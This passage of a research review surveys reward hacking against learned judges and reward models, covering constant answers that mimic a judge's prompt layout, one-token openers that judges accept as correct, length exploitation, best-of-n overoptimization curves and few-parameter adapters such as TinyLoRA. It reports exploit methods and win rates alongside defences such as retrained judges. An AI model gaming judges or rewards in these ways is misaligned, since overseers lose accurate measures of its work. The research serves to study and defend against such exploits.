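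On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 instructions, the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Constant texts that praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so that the judge misidentified where the answers began and ended, won 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues then raised the win rate to 86.5% by adding a prefix and improving it by random search, using only ten instructions from a different, public data set. The best verified model on the leaderboard had a win rate of 57.5%. The method also scored 83.0 out of 100 and 9.55 out of 10 on the other two benchmarks, although a human would have given these answers no credit.

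The search mattered more with other judges. With two Llama 3 models as judges, the hand-written text won under 3% of comparisons, but random search raised this to about 95%. A constant answer has no adjustable parameters when the benchmark runs, but finding it can take thousands of trials. Those trials are part of the optimizer's freedom, as in the statistical examples.

Two defences failed. Publishing only paraphrases of the judge's instructions left the win rate at 92.1% in a test with a Llama judge. A filter for improbable text missed the hand-written version, which was no more improbable than some of GPT-4's genuine answers.

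Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered their exploits during a training run rather than designing them. They were training a policy with a 72-billion-parameter judge, which received each question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and classified the response as correct or incorrect. The run collapsed, with the policy writing only short openers that announce a solution instead of solving the problems. The judge accepted these openers as correct.

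They then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in several languages. The table gives the percentage of these empty responses that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
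| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, the same as setting one 16-bit parameter. In these experiments, one token is enough to get nearly the maximum score from some judges. The bound on selection bias does not rule this out, because it covers random errors and these judges make the same error on most prompts.

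The last row shows the fix that worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge rejected almost all of the test responses, though none of them matched the added sentences. It still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

Other fixes were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for a smaller one. Hiding the question, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer, cut the larger judge's false positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it cut the rate only from 62.3%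 to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions anyway.

### One fixed string or many

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search for responses that fool a judge. They looked for strings of one to seven tokens among the continuations to which the judge assigned high probability, so that a policy might plausibly write them during training. When these strings replaced the whole response, they produced false positives on more than 90% of prompts in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

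That figure counts a prompt as fooled if any string in a large set works, and some sets contained hundreds. It therefore describes an attacker who chooses a response separately for each prompt, as best-of-n does. The median string, used alone, fooled the judge on 30.3% of prompts. The gap between 30% and 90% roughly measures how much an attacker loses by having to use the same response for every prompt. Some single strings did far better than the median, including one ordinary word with a comma, which worked on 50% to 87% of prompts depending on the question set.

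The strings were less effective when Li and colleagues added them to a wrong solution instead of replacing it. In this test, the strings fooled the most vulnerable judge 58.1% of the time and most of the others at most 23% of the time. The strings also worked on a different kind of scorer. A 70-billion-parameter reward model gave at least 4 out of 5 to 37.7% of a sample of bad answers without the strings, and to 80.9% with strings found using a 3-billion-parameter judge.

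The most relevant test for a policy with few tunable parameters is one in which it must find the exploit unaided during training. Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model through a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 500 mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward. In five of ten runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge on a large scale. Across these runs and a similar set on school arithmetic, 88% of the answers that the judge wrongly accepted were empty. The adapter didn't prevent exploitation, but without runs at other ranks or with full fine-tuning, we can't tell whether it reduced exploitation.

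Retraining the judge on the discovered strings prevented collapse in all ten runs and reduced the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 in 8,000 answers. It also stopped the policy from exploiting empty answers, which were not among the training strings. However, the choice of strings could matter a great deal. For another judge, training on ten strings spread over different kinds of exploit reduced the false positive rate on unfamiliar strings from 30% to 4%, while training on the ten most effective strings raised it to 98%.

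Resistance to known strings also did not guarantee stable training. One specialized judge accepted fewer than 4% of prompts in the string tests, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, this judge made up the missing answer and marked it correct.

### Length

Giving longer answers is a milder exploit than giving empty ones, but it is harder to remove because people do prefer longer answers to some extent. Zheng and colleagues give figures for AlpacaEval in which human annotators chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for Llama 3 70B. Part of a judge's preference for length therefore matches human preference, and only the excess is error relative to human choices, though people may themselves be wrong to prefer longer answers.

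*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues that comes close to a one-parameter exploit. A policy rewarded only for length performed about as well as one trained on the learned reward model. If that result holds, much of what the optimizer learned from the reward model was to write longer answers.

Researchers have tried giving the reward model a separate output to absorb the effect of length, flattening the reward at high scores, averaging several reward models and penalizing length directly. Wang and Xiong compared some remedies on an 8-billion-parameter model. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model beat its starting point in 82.2% of comparisons, or 72.7% after a statistical correction for length. With a length penalty, these figures were 76.6% and 71.0%, and with training settings tuned to control length, they were 80.2% and 66.1%. Neither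 remedy raised the length-corrected win rate against the starting point, although both helped slightly in comparisons with GPT-4.

Their own method did better on both counts. It adds a second reward for satisfying explicit rules, which a language model extracts from examples of human or model preferences. A rule counts as satisfied only if the answer is also concise. The corrected win rate rose to 77.0%. The gain apparently came more from new information about quality than from suppressing length.

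Correcting for length can also create an exploit. Zheng and colleagues' constant answer was short, so AlpacaEval's correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

### From images to tuned policies

A trained steering vector or adapter resembles a universal perturbation because it is the same for every prompt. Fort's division by n and the gap between one string and many suggest that this restricts which errors it can exploit, except for those that many prompts share, such as a judge accepting an empty answer.

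The √(d/k) law is harder to apply. Taken literally, it implies that 13 random directions among the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B would have to move about 24,000 times as far as full fine-tuning to have the same effect. Yet Morris and colleagues' 13 coefficients produced most of the desired improvement on school arithmetic. Their adapter may well have moved farther than full fine-tuning would, but its directions also come from the main directions of the weight matrices, which are probably much better than random ones. If they are better for learning arithmetic, they may also be better for exploiting a reward model.

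Limits on distance also differ between the two settings. An image attack has a natural limit, because it fails if people can see the change. A policy can change visibly unless the operator adds a KL budget or a similar limit. Such a limit could have been useful in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, where the KL divergence from the starting policy surged as the answers shrank. Suppose the starting policy leaves one answer in 1,000 empty. A policy that always gives an empty answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it, and a budget of 2 nats would cap empty answers at about 39%, regardless of how many parameters the optimizer could tune.

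An image attacker can also reach inputs that no policy would produce. Li and colleagues note that strings built by following a judge's gradient are typically so improbable that training would never sample them. A policy can find an exploit only by generating it, starting from text it already writes occasionally. This keeps policies of every size from finding the strangest attacks, but they can still learn to pad their answers, use stock phrases or say nothing.

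Finally, an image attack can succeed only by causing an error, whereas a policy can also raise its reward by getting better at the task. When Li and colleagues replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with one of 7 billion, it solved more problems and produced between 96 and 191 false positives in each of three runs, compared with an average of 655 for the smaller model. Half of the smaller model's runs had also stayed below 200, so the comparison is weak. But it suggests a risk in training very few parameters, because a policy that cannot learn to do the task better may only be able to learn the exploit.

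## Overoptimization curves: from one tuned number to a whole network

The attack experiments mostly recorded whether an attack worked. An overoptimization curve is more informative because it shows how both proxy and gold reward change as optimization proceeds. Researchers have measured these curves for best-of-n, which has one tunable number, and for reinforcement learning on a whole network. At the same proxy reward, best-of-n is not much safer than reinforcement learning, so having few tunable parameters is not enough to prevent exploitation.

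### One number against 1.2 billion

Gao and colleagues applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning to the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. For best-of-n, they varied only n. For reinforcement learning, they trained the policy's weights using the standard PPO algorithm without a KL penalty.

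With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward is close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The αd term grows as √KL, which matches the ceiling from information theory, but Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes on their data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is wrong very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

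"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy lowers α, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the first step. The paper attributes most of β to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward started to fall later.

The formulas also show how far past the peak an optimizer must go to lose all the gold reward it gained. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

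Reinforcement learning therefore looks more forgiving, but it needs much less compute to cover the same distance. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would lose the whole gain. So best-of-n is hard to overoptimize severely in practice, but only because drawing that many samples takes so much compute.

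### Comparing at equal proxy reward

At any given KL, reinforcement learning had gained less and overoptimized less than best-of-n. But equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization, so this result doesn't show that tuning 1.2 billion weights is safer than tuning one number. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before and so uses far more KL.

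When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning, which tuned over a billion parameters rather than one number, started with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reached a higher gold peak. The much larger parameter count therefore made little difference to exploitation at a given proxy reward. The comparison isn't a clean test of parameter count, since the two methods also search in completely different ways, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that parameter count is the main cause of exploitation.

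Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at each KL without measurably raising the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. Its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The wider gap is consistent with the cap on exploitation from the information-theory section, which limits the gap at a given KL but allows it to vary below that limit.

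Even within one training run, a reported KL can mislead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy B nats from its start can change the probability of any event by at most √(B/2). If the logged figures covered whole answers, accuracy could have differed from its starting value by at most 2 points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45, so it could have fallen by at most 8 points between those steps, not 17. With only 84 questions, chance could explain part of the difference, but it is more likely that the logged KL was an average per token. A 300-token answer would then have moved by about 2 nats by step 45. Anyone who set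 a KL budget from such a log would have allowed hundreds of times more movement than intended.

### Where a one-number curve turns

Khalaf and colleagues analysed why tuning a single number can produce a rise and fall. Best-of-n uses only the order in which the reward model ranks the answers. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at rank u, where u again runs from 0 to 1. Averaging over the winner's density, n·u^(n−1), gives a gold reward of

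∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The function g determines the shape of the curve. In the toy example, g(u) is u¹²(1 − u), rescaled so that its maximum is 1. Answer quality rises until the 92nd percentile of proxy reward, then falls to zero at the highest-scoring answer. With this g, the integral is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)).

| n | Average rank of the winner | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
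| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

At n = 1,000, the system returns worse answers than it would by picking at random. The operator has adjusted one number.

To find the best n, Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune. The operator collects a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, perhaps using a reward model too expensive for everyday use, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which the slope of the gold curve is zero:

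∫ g(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Increasing n slightly shifts probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones, so the factor 1 + n ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above. The curve peaks when this shift no longer improves the average answer. In the toy example, the peak is at n = √(12 × 13) ≈ 12.5, so 12 and 13 draws are equally good.

They also state a theorem that gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases, whatever the gold reward, provided it is bounded. This leaves four possible shapes, depending on how g behaves at each end:

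| Shape of the gold curve | g at the lowest ranks | g at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rising | rising |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | rising | falling |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | falling | rising |
| Steady decline | falling | falling |

The theorem is too strong as stated. If g(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, gold reward is bounded and g rises at both ends, so according to the table, gold reward should improve steadily. But the average gold reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100), which climbs from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, drops to 0.31 at n = 54, and climbs again towards 0.5. The proof applies a result about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

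In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a correct version of the claim, which is that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than g. So if g has at most one turning point, the four shapes are the only possible ones. If g has a single peak, an operator can also safely stop increasing n once gold reward stops rising. With a more complicated g, gold reward might later rise above its first peak.

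Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods on a dataset with 12,600 answers to each prompt, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without noise in a quarter of the labels, and applied them to 800 prompts. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell, especially when the labels were noisy or the proxy had little training data. In others it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before a late rise. When gold reward peaked, their methods could find the peak and stop there.

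They also tried soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy reward. With a well-chosen λ, it reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as n grew. Soft best-of-n adds a second tunable number, λ, which made the system safer because the operator set it using gold reward.

### Best-of-n curves from 2026

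Larger and more recent experiments confirm that best-of-n can overoptimize badly, but they don't show that it usually does. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. A learned reward model chose one answer, and the gold reward was whether its final answer was correct. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then measured how unusual a new answer was by the network's prediction error. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

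| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's choices were almost always wrong by n = 512. The penalty removed most of the decline on arithmetic, about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard and less than a quarter on MATH-500. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty network had seen only answers to arithmetic questions, so this worked because the reward model was a poor guide to those benchmarks, not because the network had learned them.

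Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. The model proposed n short sequences of movements, with n up to 75, and a simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the positions of objects. With that noise, raising n from 5 to 75 on a task with a frying pan increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. On a task with a soda can, the completion rate fell from 50% to 10%. On a set of tasks near people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, the rate of safe completion fell from 82% at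 n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the problem, and each single-task figure comes from ten attempts. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. The errors did more damage to safety. Violations of safety rules fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate simulator. With a larger n, the system also found more movements that looked safe in the faulty simulator but weren't. Even when the researchers made the system reject every movement it predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe choices under position noise rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75.

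Other results show little or no decline. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of the reward models in those six gave its best results at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

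*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generation. When a vision-language model chose among n images, judged accuracy over 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32. On a set of hard prompts, it rose until about n = 120 and then levelled off. Accuracy fell only on prompts that asked for new kinds of objects, by 0.6 points between n = 20 and n = 32.

A curve that is still rising at n = 32 gives limited reassurance, however. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect until n is around 1/δ. At n = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% nearly half the time, but ordinary accuracy tests of reward models average over all answers. In one of their simulations, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet gold reward still began to fall as n grew. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N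 for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly bounds how far best-of-n can fall short, with a term for the growing chance of selecting answers on which the proxy and gold rewards disagree.

### What the count of one leaves out

Best-of-n has one tunable number, but that number doesn't determine which answer wins. For an answer y that is individually improbable, the probability that best-of-n returns it is about

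n · π₀(y|x) · u(y)^(n−1),

where u(y) is its rank according to the reward model. The reward model is thus part of the policy. If it has 3 billion parameters, like Gao and colleagues' largest proxy, all 3 billion help decide the output, and n only sets how much their verdict counts.

Best-of-n also makes a new choice among n complete answers for every prompt, so it can exploit a different mistake each time. Khattar and colleagues' robot chooses again after every five control steps, so a 200-step episode can involve 40 choices among 75 scored candidates each, or 3,000 in all. A steering vector or small adapter is fixed after training, so it can't be chosen again for each prompt.

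The best-of-n curves therefore show that having few tunable parameters isn't enough to prevent overoptimization, but they are weak evidence about a 13-parameter adapter. A prompt is a closer comparison because it, too, stays the same for all inputs. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but didn't change its precision at the actual task, identifying defects. A small control that is fixed across inputs can exploit this sort of error because the judge had the same preference on many inputs.

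One advantage of a single tunable number is that it is easy to set with a small amount of gold data, too little to set 1.2 billion weights reliably. Suppose an operator measures gold reward on 800 prompts at 14 values of n, from 1 to 8,192 in powers of two, and picks the value with the highest average. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.035. By the bound on selection bias, the highest average overstates the true mean at that n by at most 0.035 × √(2 ln 14), or 0.08, in expectation.

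Gui and colleagues tested this approach by choosing a limit on n with half of each task's data and checking it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the limit raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six with bad top scores. Having few parameters helps here because the setting is chosen using gold reward. When it is chosen using proxy reward, the optimizer keeps increasing n.

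### Larger and smaller networks

Another way to study capacity is to vary the size of the network being optimized. Three sets of experiments have done this, with conflicting results.

The best evidence that smaller networks are safer comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated problems (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game) and trained networks whose parameter counts differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks tended to get more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

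In one traffic problem, the network controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed but left the stopped car making no progress. Pan and colleagues' trusted reference policy for this problem had a single hidden layer of four units.

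They also limited precision directly by rounding the car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. This test is close to the earlier idea of counting bits of control, and the result supports that idea. But stopping a car is simple enough that a tiny network could presumably represent it. The smaller networks may have missed the exploit because their training didn't find it, and a different training run might.

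The pattern didn't hold in all of these experiments. In a version of the video game where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and earned more of both the proxy and the true reward. The researchers also wrote the reward functions by hand and chose their flaws. They trained the networks from scratch, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities before anyone optimizes it against a reward model.

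Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the opposite in language models. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint and three methods, such as DPO, that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. All three methods produced the familiar rise and fall in quality. The 1-billion-parameter model moved farther from its start under the same constraint and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and with one of the methods hardly at all.

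They then measured how much of the change in an answer's log-probability could be predicted from its length alone. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and, at every model size, under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is small. If so, tightening either limit could make length exploitation a larger share of what the optimizer learns, even while a KL budget keeps its total amount down. Penalizing length changed where the curve peaked, but the curve still fell afterward.

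This result has a confound, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A 1-billion-parameter policy is therefore both a smaller optimizer and a weaker reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that a weaker reward model causes more overoptimization by itself.

Gao and colleagues' own comparison avoids this problem by holding the proxy fixed. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, although they had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. They tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, so they could easily have missed a gradual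 trend.

These findings are compatible if some exploits require more skill than others. A smaller network is safer when it is too small to discover an exploit, such as blocking a ramp to raise the average speed. But any language model can write a longer summary, and a weak one may have few other ways to raise its score. Exploits that require little skill are probably more common with reward models for language models, whose best-documented flaws include favoring length and stock phrases.

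All three comparisons also change the size of the whole network, so a smaller policy has less learned knowledge as well as fewer tunable parameters. A small adapter on a large model has few tunable parameters too, but it can draw on everything the frozen network has learned, including how to do the task and how to pad an answer.

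## Training experiments: how few parameters are enough to raise a reward

A limit on tunable parameters could reduce exploitation by making the optimizer too weak to find exploits, but on mathematics problems, training very few parameters can still raise the reward substantially. Training 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training all of them. Most of these experiments reward correct final answers, which leaves little to exploit, so they measure how much reward can be gained by training a few parameters but not how much of that gain would be false if a reward model supplied the score.

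### Thirteen parameters

TinyLoRA gets down to 13 parameters by sharing coefficients among weight matrices. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven of these matrices each, or 196 in all. If groups of g matrices share the same u coefficients, the adapter has about 196u/g parameters. With u = 1, that is 196 parameters if no matrices share, 13 if they share in groups of up to 16, and one if they all share. For a given total, Morris and colleagues recommend reducing the coefficients per matrix to one before making matrices share.

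The model was trained on GSM8K's arithmetic problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Only exactly correct answers earned a reward, and there was no KL penalty. Training one parameter raised accuracy from 76% to 80%. Accuracy reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. The improvement with 120 parameters was 95% as large as the improvement from training every weight.

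Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, did much worse at these sizes. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning.

Measuring from the 76% baseline may overstate how much the adapter taught the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another team's evaluation, which may have used different prompts or answer formats. If 88.2% is closer to what the model could already do, most of the rise from 76% to 91% came from presenting answers the way the test required.

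Harder problems give a better measure. Morris and colleagues also trained models of two sizes on 8,523 difficult competition problems and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are shares of the gain from full training.

| Coefficients | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| One per 16 matrices | 16 parameters: 37.1% (29%) | 13 parameters: 50.1% (66%) |
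| One per matrix | 252 parameters: 45.0% (80%) | 196 parameters: 53.2% (87%) |
| Two per matrix | 504 parameters: 46.1% (88%) | 392 parameters: 54.4% (95%) |
| Every weight | 48.0% | 55.2% |

The full-training figures come from the other team's runs, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so small differences mean little. But the larger model clearly benefited more from a tiny adapter. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family and expect that a handful of parameters will be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks. If so, any fixed limit on the number of parameters will restrain optimizers less as models grow.

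### Where small adapters stop working

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the model. *How Low Can You Go* tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, in 2,098 training runs. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO gained 6.9 points on a competition benchmark with four parameters and 16.9 points with 256, compared with 28.5 points for a LoRA adapter with 81 million. On models of similar size from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, training four or fewer parameters gained at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. If so, the adapter may be bringing out something the model had already learned.

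The search method also matters. With so few parameters, an optimizer can explore the whole range of settings instead of moving step by step from the starting point. *How Low Can You Go* used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters and uses it to choose which settings to try next. With two parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, this gained 7.1 points, compared with 2.2 for GRPO. Averaged over four model families, Bayesian optimization needed about 2,000 sampled answers to overtake the final accuracy that GRPO reached after about 101,000. This comparison used each model's single most likely answer. The advantage of Bayesian optimization faded with eight or more parameters.

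That result is a concern for anyone who limits the number of tunable parameters for safety. A model with few tunable parameters can express fewer policies, but an optimizer can search them more thoroughly. If one of those policies exploits the reward model, a method like this is more likely to find it than ordinary training.

Within the larger range of parameter counts that engineers normally use, training fewer parameters hardly weakens reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, using the best learning rate for each. On two sets of math problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning while training about 3 million parameters instead of 8 billion. The company chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its math, which would obscure the effect of reinforcement learning.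 In a larger experiment on Qwen3-8B, the learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical.

The location of the parameters mattered more than their number. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

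In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by training LoRA adapters on a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that could already reason at length. Their best version solved 43% of the problems in a 30-question competition, matching the best of five versions of the same model in which all parameters were trained. They suggest that LoRA works so well here because it quickly learns the rewarded format of reasoning while leaving the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

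Adding parameters can make an optimizer weaker. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained LoRA adapters of eight ranks on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse on the same model, so the cause is probably the training recipe and not rank alone. The reward was mainly for correct answers, so the collapse looks like failed training rather than exploitation.

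Kazakov and Javat also measured how many directions each update used. The collapsed adapters concentrated their changes in a small fraction of the available directions. Full fine-tuning also used fewer directions than some specially structured adapters that had less than 0.6% as many tunable parameters. The number of tunable parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many directions an update uses.

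### One bit per answer

Morris and colleagues and Thinking Machines both explain these results by how little information a reward contains. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the update from one answer is

(gradient of the answer's log-probability) × (its reward minus the average reward).

The first factor depends on the model and the answer but not on the reward function, so all the information in the update about the reward function comes from the second factor, which is a single number. If that number can take B distinguishable values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward, or one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

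A written solution contains far more information than a reward. Thinking Machines gives roughly one bit per token as typical, so a 300-token solution contains about 300 bits. Supervised training doesn't show the model which bits matter, so it has to learn the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many sampled answers.

In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplied at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. The GSM8K runs that Morris and colleagues describe supplied at most 90,000 bits, from 7,500 problems, four answers each and three passes. But their 13 parameters could store only 208 bits, so the information argument doesn't fully explain why they were enough. The rest of the explanation must be that the frozen network could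 already do most of what the task required. (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compute guarantees similar to the bits-of-control bound.)

The argument also applies to reward models, except that their graded scores can supply more than one bit per answer, up to 8 bits if the optimizer can distinguish 256 levels. This is still far less than a written solution supplies, so small adapters should be able to learn what a reward model scores highly, including any simple, consistent errors in its scoring.

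### What the trained vectors do

Steering vectors are constant, so they show more clearly what a small control changes. Sinii and colleagues trained one per layer on four models and two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in a required format. The vectors recovered 80% to 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning in seven of the eight cases and exceeded it in the eighth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K with either method. Two of the models started below 2%, presumably because they rarely used the required format, so part of their gain came from learning to use it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering vectors can also be enough to raise the reward when it comes from a learned model of which images people prefer.

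*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time to see its effect. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Change to the model | Parameters or settings | Accuracy |
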